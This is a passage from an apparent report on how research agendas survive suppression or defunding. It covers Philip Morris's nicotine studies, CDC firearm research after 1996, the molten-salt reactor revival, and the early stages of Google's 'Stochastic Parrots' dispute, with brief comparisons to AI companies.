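On April 5 Charles called DeNoble in, praised his work and told him to stop the experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble says the company's explanation was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. Philip Morris had promoted him the previous August, a month after making him withdraw the paper, so poor work is an unlikely explanation.

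When DeNoble returned the next week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone. But the company still had the group's formal reports in its central files, and government lawyers used several of them as evidence two decades later.

DeNoble found a job in brain research at a drug company, but his confidentiality agreement with Philip Morris had no end date. When he asked for permission to publish in 1985, Philip Morris refused. In 1986 he and Mele submitted the self-administration and brain papers anyway, and spoke about their work at two conferences. A Philip Morris lawyer wrote to DeNoble after each talk, the second time threatening action. He and Mele were too late to stop the brain paper, but they withdrew the self-administration paper for a second time. When investigators from the Food and Drug Administration contacted DeNoble in February 1994, he told them he was bound by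 a secrecy agreement. He testified to a House subcommittee that April.

### The company's explanation

Two weeks before DeNoble's appearance, William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, told the same subcommittee that the charge of suppression was false. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, he said DeNoble had published two papers and five abstracts on related questions. Campbell also said that the withdrawn manuscript described nicotine as a weak reinforcer and reported no physical dependence, and that other researchers had already shown nicotine to be reinforcing.

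Campbell was right that the manuscript did not call nicotine addictive, although newspapers reported that it did. But his argument doesn't explain why the company withdrew a paper that a journal had accepted. If the finding was already well known, scientists would have learned little from the paper, but people suing Philip Morris could have quoted the company's own laboratory.

The company also said it knew of one instance in which DeNoble had failed to put a manuscript through its review process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994). That is consistent with what he did in 1986, but not with the 1983 paper, which he says the company had reviewed and approved.

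DeNoble is the main source for what managers said to him, and he now earns his living by lecturing, mostly on drug addiction and the brain. But others support important parts of his account. The journal's editor, Herbert Barry, confirmed in Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* that the company had forced the 1983 withdrawal. Mele testified that Charles had told him the tolerance study could not appear because it showed tolerance and dependence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Trial Record* (2004) shows that Philip Morris then declined to cross-examine him, and that the judge remarked that "everybody's mouth is hanging open".

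That judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the tobacco companies had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported. Philip Morris said it would appeal and called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

### How long the findings were delayed

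In 1989 two researchers at Canada's Addiction Research Foundation published a very similar experiment in the journal that had accepted DeNoble's paper. Their rats also pressed a lever for nicotine, and mecamylamine reduced the pressing while hexamethonium did not. The researchers did not cite DeNoble or Mele, so they probably reached the result independently. Their paper appeared about six years after DeNoble's should have. Jack Henningfield of the National Institute on Drug Abuse told Deseret News that the withdrawal of DeNoble's paper had set the field back by at least that long.

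Six years is a reasonable estimate of the delay in developing a reliable way to study nicotine in rats. Earlier methods had produced low nicotine intake or had depended on hungry rats and food, which led some researchers to doubt that nicotine was much of a reinforcer. The delay to the public health verdict was probably much shorter, because government-funded research had found nicotine reinforcing by 1981 and the surgeon general declared it addictive in 1988 without DeNoble's paper. Some specialists also knew about the work. DeNoble had sent Henningfield a draft, and Campbell told Congress that Henningfield had cited it in a 1984 review.

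Publication in 1983 would not have ended the scientific argument either. In *High Reinforcing Efficacy of Nicotine in Non-Human Primates* (2007), Le Foll, Wertheim and Goldberg still described a "persistent controversy" over whether laboratory animals will work for nicotine. A later commentary, *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, argues that most of the animal studies supporting the idea are flawed and that better ones show nicotine is at best a very weak reinforcer.

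DeNoble and Mele's paper came out in Psychopharmacology in 2006, at least 22 years late and 17 years after the Canadian study. The acetaldehyde research took about as long to reappear. The laboratory had reported in 1982 that acetaldehyde strengthened nicotine's effect, and in 2005 other researchers published evidence that it helped adolescent rats learn to take nicotine. Outsiders may have taken longer to study acetaldehyde because it was a much less obvious thing to test than nicotine alone. DeNoble testified that the company chose not to continue the research on the safer cigarette. Independent scientists had little reason to take it up because only a cigarette company could sell the result.

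### INBIFO, the laboratory in Germany

Philip Morris could also do animal research at INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne that it bought through a Swiss subsidiary. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) reconstructs the laboratory's history from internal documents. In 1970 Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president, recommended INBIFO as somewhere to do things "which we are reluctant to do in this country". A Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, acted as go-between so that the company had little direct contact with the laboratory. He dealt with Thomas Osdene, the research director who also oversaw DeNoble's work.

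INBIFO studied how toxic cigarette smoke is. In 1982 it exposed rats for 21 days either to the smoke that a smoker draws in or to sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of the cigarette and makes up much of the smoke that people nearby breathe. A quarter to half as much sidestream smoke caused the same effects. Diethelm and colleagues traced more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989, but the laboratory's researchers apparently published nothing on the subject until 1994. Philip Morris called the allegations false and misleading. Two of the three authors worked for anti-smoking organizations. Rylander had sued them for libel over earlier statements about him, but a Geneva court found those statements true.

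INBIFO did not take over DeNoble's research agenda. Philip Morris had owned the lab for a decade before he arrived, and there is no sign that the lever-pressing experiments moved there. But the company was evidently willing to keep studying the dangers of smoking where it could control who saw the results, which makes its 1983 idea of sending DeNoble's group to Switzerland easier to understand. The company's publications left out most of its research.

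### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

An AI company could have similar reasons to suppress a result. Evidence that it knew a model was dangerous might be used against it in court or by a regulator. Disputes over ethics papers at Google and exit agreements at OpenAI have also concerned what a company's researchers are allowed to say. Philip Morris executives wanted to know more about acetaldehyde and still closed the laboratory, which suggests that a sponsor's interest in a team's results does little to protect the team.

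The motives are less alike. Philip Morris's researchers assumed that people bought cigarettes for nicotine's effect on the brain, so the company could not remove that effect without losing customers. An AI company usually benefits when its models do what people ask, and alignment research may help with that, so the company has a commercial reason to fund the work and even to publish much of it. But if researchers found that a profitable model should not be on sale, the company would be in a position closer to Philip Morris's.

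Independent rediscovery is also harder in AI. The Canadian researchers could get the rats, pumps and nicotine they needed without a cigarette company's help. Outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on an unreleased AI model, and a similar model may behave differently. They also have less time. Nicotine did not change between 1983 and 1989, but an AI company would probably have replaced its model several times in six years.

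## US firearm injury research after Congress cut its funding in 1996

In 1996 Congress redirected the money for CDC's firearm injury research and told the agency not to promote gun control. It did not ban any studies or close anything, but CDC's managers concluded that further work on guns was too risky. CDC did very little firearm injury research for the next two decades, while university researchers continued parts of the agenda with other money. Large federal grants returned in 2020, but by then the field was short of trained people.

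### What the program studied

CDC's firearm research program was part of its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control (the Injury Center), which also studied car crashes, fires, falls and drownings. Firearm research took about $2.6 million of the center's $43 million budget in 1996. In the Congressional Record (1996), John Porter, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, said CDC treated gun injuries like any other health problem by measuring them, looking for risk factors, designing interventions and testing which ones worked.

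In 1993, Arthur Kellermann and colleagues reported that a gun in the home was associated with a higher risk of homicide, a finding that angered gun owners' groups. They had compared people killed in homes with neighbors of the same sex, race and age range. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott, 2019), testimony to a House subcommittee, the economist John Lott objected that people in danger are more likely to buy guns, so the guns may not have caused the extra deaths. Similarly, recent hospital patients die more often than their neighbors, mostly because they were already ill. The objection is reasonable, because matching people by age and neighborhood cannot remove every difference in the danger they face, but it supports doing better studies rather than fewer.

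### The charge of advocacy

The National Rifle Association (NRA) and its allies in Congress also complained that CDC was funding political advocacy. In *Defunding CDC's Nat'l Center For Injury Prevention & Control* (1999), the NRA's lobbying arm cited a newsletter, published with a grant from the center, that urged readers to "organize a picket at gun manufacturing sites". It also cited a magazine article in which Mark Rosenberg, the center's director, envisioned a long campaign to convince Americans that guns are a "public health menace". In the House debate, Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, said that a group the center sponsored had kept a doctor out of a meeting because the doctor's organization did not share the group's beliefs about handguns.

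The newsletter is the best evidence for this view. Bob Barr, another opponent of the program, told the House that even CDC's director had agreed that the newsletter's advice was improper. Supporters replied that the program had passed three outside reviews and that scientists vetted grant applications. These points answer the charge of biased research better than they answer the complaint about the newsletter. But Congress could have dealt with the newsletter by banning advocacy, without cutting the money for research.

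### A ban on advocacy and a loss of money

Besides cutting the funding, Congress attached a condition to a budget law, now called the Dickey Amendment, that none of CDC's money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House that he and Robert Livingston, a Louisiana Republican, had sponsored this wording after Dickey proposed something stricter. Obey, at least, expected legitimate research to continue. The committee's report accepted that CDC might need to collect data on gun violence and said that research should be objective.

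Dickey separately persuaded the committee to move $2.6 million, the amount CDC had been spending on firearm research, to centers that train health workers for underserved areas. The final law left the money in CDC's budget, but the report accompanying it set aside the same amount for traumatic brain injury, as Schwartz (2019) explains in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*. Such a report binds an agency only if the law incorporates it, but an agency that ignores one risks trouble with the committee that sets its budget.

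CDC officials understood that the rider allowed research. In remarks Schwartz quotes, they later told the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that they had limited firearm research because the agency had already lost the money once and had learned that it could lose more if the work continued.

According to Greenberg (2018) in *Spending bill's gun research line*, CDC kept funding some firearm studies for a few years, but the money plummeted after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999. Rosenberg saw the rider as a warning to CDC, but also as a compromise that let nervous lawmakers keep paying for other injury research.

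Managers were also cautious because the word "promote" was vague. In 2015 House Republicans wrote that the rule covered research that could be used "in any manner to result in a future policy" limiting access to guns. Researchers cannot predict how other people will use their results, so on this reading almost any study of gun injuries was risky. The committee dropped this language two years later.

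In 2011 Congress extended the rider to the whole health department, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH told the auditors that it did not find the rule so limiting. This suggests that the threat to CDC's budget mattered more than the rider's wording, but the two agencies differed less than NIH's statement implies. President Obama told the department's agencies in 2013 to study gun violence, yet *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the years that followed.

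### How much research was lost

Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, claimed that academic publishing on firearm violence fell by 60 percent between 1996 and 2010. Lott disputed this, finding that the number of medical journal articles on firearms was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while the number on all subjects grew by 133 percent. The two claims are largely compatible, because the campaigners had measured firearm research as a share of all research. If a field's output stays flat while the total grows by 133 percent, its share falls by 57 percent.

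Without the cuts, firearm research might have grown along with the rest of medicine, so a flat number of papers doesn't show that the cuts were harmless. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared papers on young people and firearms with papers on other leading causes of death. Between 1991 and 2010, the firearm papers increased less than expected. This comparison is a stronger design than a simple count, but gun deaths also fell during the 1990s, which may have reduced interest in the subject even without the cuts.

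There is some evidence of an absolute decline too. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* reports a decline in the clinical, life and social sciences that began around 2000 and lasted about a decade. Lott's own page counts fit this pattern, with medical journals printing 753 pages on firearms in 2002 and 456 in 2012.

The best-known estimate of the shortfall compares guns with other causes of death. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, collected the death rate, federal research funding and number of papers for each of 30 leading causes. They fitted the line log F = a + b log D, where D is the death rate and F is the funding from 2004 to 2015, and a second line for papers. The lines give the funding and number of papers expected for a cause with a given death rate.

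| Gun violence, 2004–2015 | Predicted | Actual | Actual as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Papers | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

The gap is very large, but this method cannot show what caused it. Stark and Shah had no data from before 1996, so they could not rule out that gun research was already unusually scarce. Injuries in general attract little research, and falls were even more underfunded than guns. The study's search also covered only medical literature, so it missed much of the work by economists and criminologists.

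The prediction also doesn't show how much money gun research should get because, as Lott points out, a dollar may save more lives when spent on one cause of death than on another. Government funding also may not follow deaths closely. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, which looked at underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet, found a correlation of only 0.16 between deaths and federal research money.

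The amount of federal spending on this research is uncertain. Stark and Shah's total works out to about $1.8 million a year. Lott found about $3 million a year for 2008 to 2014, while The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, put the average at under $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015. All three used the same federal database, so much of the difference probably comes from which projects they counted. Many of the projects were mainly about suicide, alcohol or drugs and dealt with guns only incidentally.

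### Who stayed in the field

Cassandra Crifasi of Johns Hopkins University recalls in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that fewer than ten people in public health worked full-time on firearm injury research when she entered the field around 2010.

In *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, Wiebe (2024) traced who trained whom in firearm research over fifty years. His first generation consists of authors who started publishing on firearms without an experienced firearm researcher as senior author. He counted 17 such authors entering the field in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. Newcomers therefore kept publishing despite the funding gap, though many probably studied guns alongside other subjects.

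The field was less successful at training successors. Only 35 percent of second-generation authors later helped a third-generation author publish a first firearm paper. Wiebe started with prominent researchers he knew of and followed their co-authors, so his map is incomplete. Some second-generation authors also entered the field too recently to have trained anyone. Without figures for another field, it is hard to tell how much of the problem was due to the lack of money.

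### Foundations and states as temporary hosts

Research groups continued at universities such as Michigan, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Davis. Lott lists some of the field's funding sources. The Fund for a Safer Future, a group of foundations, had assembled $16 million by late 2013, and in 2018 the RAND Corporation announced a $20 million research fund. Michael Bloomberg gave a large but unknown amount to the public health school at Johns Hopkins. California moved to provide $5 million in 2016 and New Jersey $2 million in 2018. Washington State gave $1 million to a university program, according to the CUNY School of Public Health (2019). The Justice Department's research institute also continued to fund work on gun crime.

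Much of this money arrived more than fifteen years after the cut, too late for researchers who had needed a first grant in 2000. Lott says the Fund for a Safer Future also spent part of its money building support for stronger gun laws. If so, the cut may have pushed some researchers toward funders with a declared position on gun control, which is not what Dickey said he wanted.

Lott argues that researchers needed little outside money. Only about 15 percent of the firearm papers he checked from 1992 to 2013 named a funder, and he says most social science can use data that the FBI or CDC has already collected. This helps explain why papers kept appearing after the cut, since a professor can analyze existing death records on a university salary. It also suggests that the cut hurt research that needs new data, such as trials of prevention programs, which have to recruit people and follow them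 for months or years.

Crifasi told The Trace that foundation grants make it harder to study a problem's epidemiology in depth or to look at several outcomes at once. Study designs also differed by funder in later grants. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found 27 experimental studies among the papers that federal health agencies had helped fund and none among those funded by the Justice Department's institute. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes the data researchers inherited from the long funding gap as "disordered and highly segmented" and useful only for narrow studies.

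### The return of federal money

In 2018 Congress acknowledged that CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence but added no money. A bipartisan deal in December 2019 provided $25 million for fiscal year 2020, split between CDC and NIH (KFF Health News, *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s*, 2019). The Dickey Amendment stayed in force. Rosenberg, whose program it had helped stop, wanted to keep it because it gave lawmakers political cover to vote for the research.

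Lin and colleagues report that NIH awarded about $33.5 million a year for firearm injury research from 2020 to 2022, and CDC about $16.3 million. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reports that clinical trials on gun violence increased by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent between 2017–19 and 2020–22.

The new funding probably explains only part of the increase in publications. Lott's counts had been rising steeply since 2013, and many projects that started in 2020 would not have published by 2022. A Columbia University team that received $2 million in 2021 and 2023 had published five studies by late 2024, which is fast for new research on school shootings. The rise in trials is better evidence that the grants made a difference, because trials are expensive and researchers usually register them near the start of the work.

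New people also arrived quickly. Crifasi remembers about 60 researchers at a 2018 conference on children, teenagers and firearms, and 700 at a general firearm research conference in 2023. The second conference had a broader scope, so the comparison overstates the growth, but the field was clearly expanding. Some newcomers had experience in other subjects. One grant to Massachusetts General Hospital was partly meant to help a specialist in youth drug use become a firearm researcher.

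Established groups were best placed to use the money. The Trace found that Michigan received 23 percent of the $137.1 million it counted since 2020, and that researchers in seven states received 64 percent. Kelly Drane, research director at the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, blamed the uneven distribution on a shortage of researchers caused by the freeze and said, "The field has to be rebuilt."

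Even after funding increased, The Trace found no CDC or NIH grants on how guns move from legal sale to criminals, although leading researchers had named this as a priority in 2018. The Trace did not count any work the Justice Department may have funded on the subject. Another set of budget riders, which began in 2003, stops the federal firearms bureau from giving outsiders the contents of its database on guns recovered by police, so a researcher who won a grant would still have trouble getting the data.

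### The 2025 cuts at the Injury Center

The renewed program had no permanent protection. In November 2023 the House voted to bring back the freeze, but the effort stalled. The health department's job cuts in April 2025 affected the Injury Center as well as the mining researchers at NIOSH. In early 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote of recent proposals to eliminate federal funding for firearm injury research.

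In September 2026 members of both parties were still asking the health secretary to address staff shortages and hiring barriers at the center, according to Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026). Without enough staff, CDC will struggle to award and supervise grants even if Congress keeps funding them. The center also collects injury data, so a long shortage could hurt the low-cost studies that sustained the field after 1996.

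If CDC pulled back from firearm injury research again, it would probably do less damage than the first time. NIH now spends about twice as much on the subject, and many more people work on it. But NIH's money also depends on Congress, and many of the new researchers are early in their careers, when even a short gap in funding can force them out. The American Public Health Association's *Urge Congress to support funding for gun violence prevention research* was already asking supporters to lobby for funding in the 2027 budget.

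## Molten-salt reactor research, revived from its written records

Firearm research survived years of scarce funding because some university researchers never stopped. Research on molten-salt reactors came much closer to stopping after the US government ended its main program in 1976, yet Chinese researchers started up a new reactor of this kind in 2023. The American researchers were trying to build a power source and saw safety as one of its advantages, so their work was not safety research in the same sense as the study of mine explosions. This report includes the case because it helps show how much of a research agenda can be continued from documents after most of the people have left.

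### A reactor with liquid fuel

Ordinary nuclear plants hold their fuel in solid rods. Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee instead dissolved the fuel in a hot fluoride salt, which American Scientist (2010) describes as about as viscous as water. The salt flowed through the core, where splitting atoms heated it, and then passed its heat to a second salt outside the core.

The molten-salt reactor came from an attempt to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. When interest in the aircraft faded in 1956, Alvin Weinberg, who led the laboratory, hired H. G. MacPherson to find out whether the same fuel could run a power plant. *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (MacPherson, 1985) recalls that in 1959 a task force of outside experts compared three liquid-fuel reactors and thought the molten-salt design was the most likely to be technically feasible. The government dropped the other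 two.

The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment first sustained a chain reaction in June 1965. In December 1966 it ran at full power, about 8 megawatts of heat, for 30 days without a break, and it did so for most of the next 15 months. In 1969 it became the first reactor to use uranium-233 as its only fissile fuel. Oak Ridge shut it down that December to free money for other parts of the program.

The long-term goal was a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, in this case by turning thorium into uranium-233. In a 1964 talk printed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, program director R. B. Briggs called cheap electricity from thorium the "primary mission" of its reactor development.

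The safety claims rested mostly on the physics of the salt. It barely evaporates at operating temperature, so the reactor does not need high pressure, and little would push radioactive material out if a pipe broke. The salt also expands as it heats, which leaves less fuel in the core and slows the reaction. MacPherson considered catastrophic accidents extremely unlikely, though he admitted that the whole fuel circuit becomes highly radioactive and that repairs would need remote handling. A small experiment that ran for a few years gives these claims only limited support, because it cannot show how a large power plant would behave in an accident.

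### Why the program ended

The experiment also exposed three technical problems. MacPherson says that Oak Ridge later found an answer to each.

| Problem | Cause | Oak Ridge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel's nickel alloy hardened under radiation | Helium collected at the boundaries between grains of metal | Fine carbide particles in the alloy, to hold the helium in place |
| Radioactive tritium could escape through hot metal | Neutrons produced it from lithium in the salt | A different salt in the second circuit, to capture it |
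| Tiny cracks appeared inside the pipes | Tellurium, a product of fission, attacked the metal | Keeping about 2% of the uranium in another chemical form |

The US Atomic Energy Commission funded the molten-salt research, and in 1972 its reactor division assessed the work in *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor*. The division considered both the technical problems and how much government and industry would have to commit. According to MacPherson, it concluded that even after engineers had solved the problems, development would require assurances of large resources "in light of" other, higher-priority energy projects. The division was also running the most important of those projects, a breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

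MacPherson complains that the division wrote its evaluation before Oak Ridge had solved the tritium and tellurium problems, and he doubts that anyone in government reassessed those problems afterward. His complaint is fair, but Oak Ridge had closed its reactor in 1969, so it could not test the later solutions in a working reactor.

Competition for money was probably decisive in ending the program. In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years for work ending in a demonstration reactor. The sodium-cooled breeder was expected to cost about $400 million a year by 1975. The commission rejected the proposal and in January 1973 ordered Oak Ridge to stop. A year later it reinstated the program, for reasons MacPherson never understood. Oak Ridge then asked for $720 million, but the government refused again and in 1976 closed the program "for budgetary reasons".

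MacPherson thought the program's support was too concentrated in Oak Ridge, the only place where people really understood the technology, while the rival breeder program funded work all over the country. His colleagues had also chosen to wait until their experiment succeeded before asking for a larger program, and by then the rival had too much momentum. Yet an industry group that included 15 electric utilities concluded in 1971 that the technology was ready for a demonstration plant.

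The government's decision looks better in hindsight than its reasons did at the time. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, so uranium stayed plentiful. By 1985 MacPherson himself thought nobody would need a breeder before about 2035 to 2050, and he favored a simpler molten-salt reactor that did not breed. A detailed estimate from 1970 had put the cost of a molten-salt plant within 1 percent of that of an ordinary one, but he conceded that only construction could confirm it. His own cost estimate for the 1960s experiment had doubled by the time engineers finished the detailed design.

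### How the records survived

Oak Ridge left unusually good records. The program issued 36 periodic progress reports, the last covering the months to February 1976. *Indexed Abstracts of Selected References on Molten-Salt Reactor Technology* (Cardwell and Haubenreich, December 1971) summarized 321 reports and articles and indexed them by keyword, author and subject. The program had already survived one order to close when Haubenreich, Cardwell and Engel wrote *The Molten-Salt Reactor Information System* (1975), so the staff had good reason to think about future readers.

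For the next three decades the agenda was nearly dormant. Oak Ridge still produced some paper studies, including a 1980 design for a reactor that could run for 30 years without fuel processing. MacPherson also knew of interested researchers in Japan, Italy, France, India and the Soviet Union. He wrote that the knowledge, "as preserved on paper", was available to any group that wanted to resume the work.

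Kirk Sorensen, a young NASA engineer, noticed a 1958 book called *Fluid Fuel Reactors* on a colleague's shelf, according to the Wired article *Uranium Is So Last Century* (2009). He spent months working through it, although he did not at first understand the nuclear terminology. He later helped get Oak Ridge's archives scanned and linked to them from his blog, where a community of engineers and amateurs formed. Another enthusiast, Hoglund, hosts an online archive, *Fluid Fluorides and Chlorides Reactor Research and Development on Molten Salt Reactors*, with a long list of the same reports. University librarians also digitized some of them, including Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Molten-Salt Reactor Program Semiannual Progress Report for Period Ending August 31, 1968* (1969).

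Because the reports were public, newcomers could build on them without Oak Ridge's permission, as researchers can with open papers and code in AI. Terrestrial Energy took much of its reactor design from Oak Ridge's work on the type of reactor described in the 1980 study. In 2025 it announced plans for a plant in Texas, but as of 2026 nobody has built a commercial molten-salt reactor.

The revival drew on people as well as documents. Hoglund learned about these reactors in 1993 from Uri Gat, who had been publishing on them since the 1960s, and he thanks Oak Ridge's "Old Boys" for their help. Retired members of the program also gave another company paper copies of hundreds of reports and internal documents, according to Flibe Energy's *Flibrary*. If interest had returned thirty years later, the reports might still have existed, but hardly anyone could have explained them.

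### China's thorium reactor

The revival has gone furthest in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics built a small reactor, TMSR-LF1, in the northwestern province of Gansu. *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, gives the main dates. The program began in 2011 and chose a site in 2017. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in October 2023 and reached full power in June 2024. The operators added thorium in October 2024, and in November 2025 the institute reported that the reactor had converted thorium into uranium fuel.

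Posch (2025) reported in *China’s TMSR-LF1 Molten Salt Thorium Reactor Begins Live Refueling Operations* that operators could add fuel to the TMSR-LF1 while it was running. In August 2026 China's National Energy Administration described the reactor as the world's only operating liquid-fuel molten-salt reactor loaded with thorium, according to 钛媒体's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* (2026).

The thorium results go beyond anything in Oak Ridge's operating records. Oak Ridge had left thorium out of the salt to keep its experiment simple, and it used uranium-233 that other reactors had made. But the Chinese reactor is smaller, with 2 megawatts of heat compared with Oak Ridge's 8, and converting some thorium is a much easier test than breeding. The institute plans a 10-megawatt research reactor next and a demonstration plant of around 100 megawatts by about 2035.

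The Chinese team took twelve years from the start of its program to a chain reaction. Oak Ridge took five years from the start of design, or about fifteen counting the aircraft research that came first. The old reports may have saved a few years, but the comparison is crude. China had better computers, probably faced stricter safety rules, and chose a site only after six years. The published timeline doesn't show how heavily the team relied on Oak Ridge's work.

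### What later teams had to relearn

Information in the old reports was hard to find. When a team at Idaho National Laboratory looked for Oak Ridge's methods of cleaning the fuel salt, it found the information spread across numerous reports from several decades. A breeder reactor needs this cleaning because waste products absorb neutrons. The team's *Molten Salt Reactor Salt Processing* (2018) summarizes 752 citations. Many public scans also had text too poor to search easily, so volunteers trying to make computer drawings of the 1960s reactor ran the documents through character recognition again, according to openmsr's *msr archive*.

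Researchers have also had to rebuild their ability to do experiments. In 1969 Oak Ridge tested ways to strip xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, out of the salt. More than fifty years later the same laboratory was designing instruments to track such gases in a new salt loop and measuring how material moves between bubbles and salt. GAIN, a US program that gives nuclear companies access to the national laboratories, lists reports on this work from 2023 and 2024, along with others on starting up a second test facility and trying out new sensors. Some of this is new science, since the researchers want data for computer models that didn't exist in 1969. But they also needed working pumps, loops and instruments, and people who had run them, which they couldn't get from old reports.

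Metals may be the clearest case. Oak Ridge had spent two decades studying which alloys could hold hot salt, yet the Chinese team developed its own nickel alloy, GH3535, and 蕃新聞 still calls materials the most important engineering obstacle to a large plant. In October 2026 the Dutch research organization TNO and a reactor company began a program to produce the corrosion data and models they need to qualify materials, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme* (2026). Some of this work would still have been needed with better records, because Oak Ridge never ran a reactor for the decades that a power plant must last, and a new design may use different metals or salts. MacPherson warned in 1985 that large components were still at a "primitive" stage and that any new program would run into unexpected difficulties.

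The technical reports also leave out why the program stopped. Hoglund tells his readers that the documents in his archive don't explain it, and in 2010 he wrote a four-page explanation himself. The omission mattered because an outsider could easily have mistaken a budget decision for a technical one. MacPherson said that foreign supporters found it hard to overcome the stigma of the reactor having been abandoned by the country that developed it.

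### Could a country forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made a stronger claim about a better-funded technology. They argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which could vanish if design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, because the old designers would have no successors to teach. The bomb would then be "uninvented" in the limited sense that later engineers would have to reinvent it in part, even if they had detailed records.

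MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), included the history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Physicists there understood the basic idea by early 1943 and expected the rest to be easy. The first staffing plan called for 43 people, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, who described relying on judgment acquired through practice and nuclear tests. Finally, they examined the Soviet and British bomb programs, which both started by trying to copy an American design but had to work much of it out again.

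The Los Alamos evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of what the laboratory lacked in 1943, such as how plutonium from reactors behaves, was ordinary scientific knowledge that people later wrote down. The Soviet case is also hard to interpret, because Soviet engineers had to build an entire nuclear industry before they could make a bomb from any plans.

A cleaner test came in 1952, when the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, with access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge. Its first two weapons tests failed, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal. But the laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only possible cause.

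Dennis also gives the best reply to the idea that such knowledge can be lost. He argues that missing know-how makes a program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably won't stop it. Some know-how also gets built into equipment. Copying DNA in a laboratory once required a technician with "golden hands", and now researchers buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that later engineers would know a bomb is possible, which would keep them from giving up too soon, and that they could learn related skills in the civilian nuclear industry. These engineers might also manage with a cruder weapon than earlier programs had wanted.

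The molten-salt revival fits the weaker version of the argument. Newcomers knew that a molten-salt reactor had worked, and work on other kinds of reactors had sustained nuclear engineering as a field. The newcomers could resume the agenda, but slowly and with many new experiments. The case does not show what would happen after two generations, since only 35 years separated the American closure from the start of China's program and some veterans were still alive to help.

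American weapons laboratories have so far avoided such a gap, but only through deliberate effort. The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992. In 2005, the head of its nuclear weapons agency said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". The laboratories used supercomputers and small underground plutonium experiments to train a new generation of scientists. Even so, senior managers said confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgment, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

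## Corporate AI ethics teams broken up between 2020 and 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta all dismissed or reassigned staff who studied how AI systems harm people, for example by treating racial groups differently. One of their methods is now common across the industry, but some research that depended on internal data stopped. Researchers who study a company's AI products from the inside often can't easily resume their work after they leave, because the company keeps the products and the data. The engineers who revived the molten-salt reactor had an easier task because they could read Oak Ridge's reports and build their own test equipment.

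### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In autumn 2020 Gebru and several co-authors submitted a paper called "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to an academic conference. It was about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained the draft from one of the co-authors, the linguist Emily Bender. In it, Gebru and her co-authors argued that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, that models pick up racist and sexist language from the internet, and that fluent text can fool people into thinking a model understands what it writes.

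In November, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, according to Grant and Bass (2021) in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints emails giving both sides' accounts of the review. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Managers then called a meeting at a few hours' notice, ordered her to retract the paper by the following week, and would not tell her who had criticized it.

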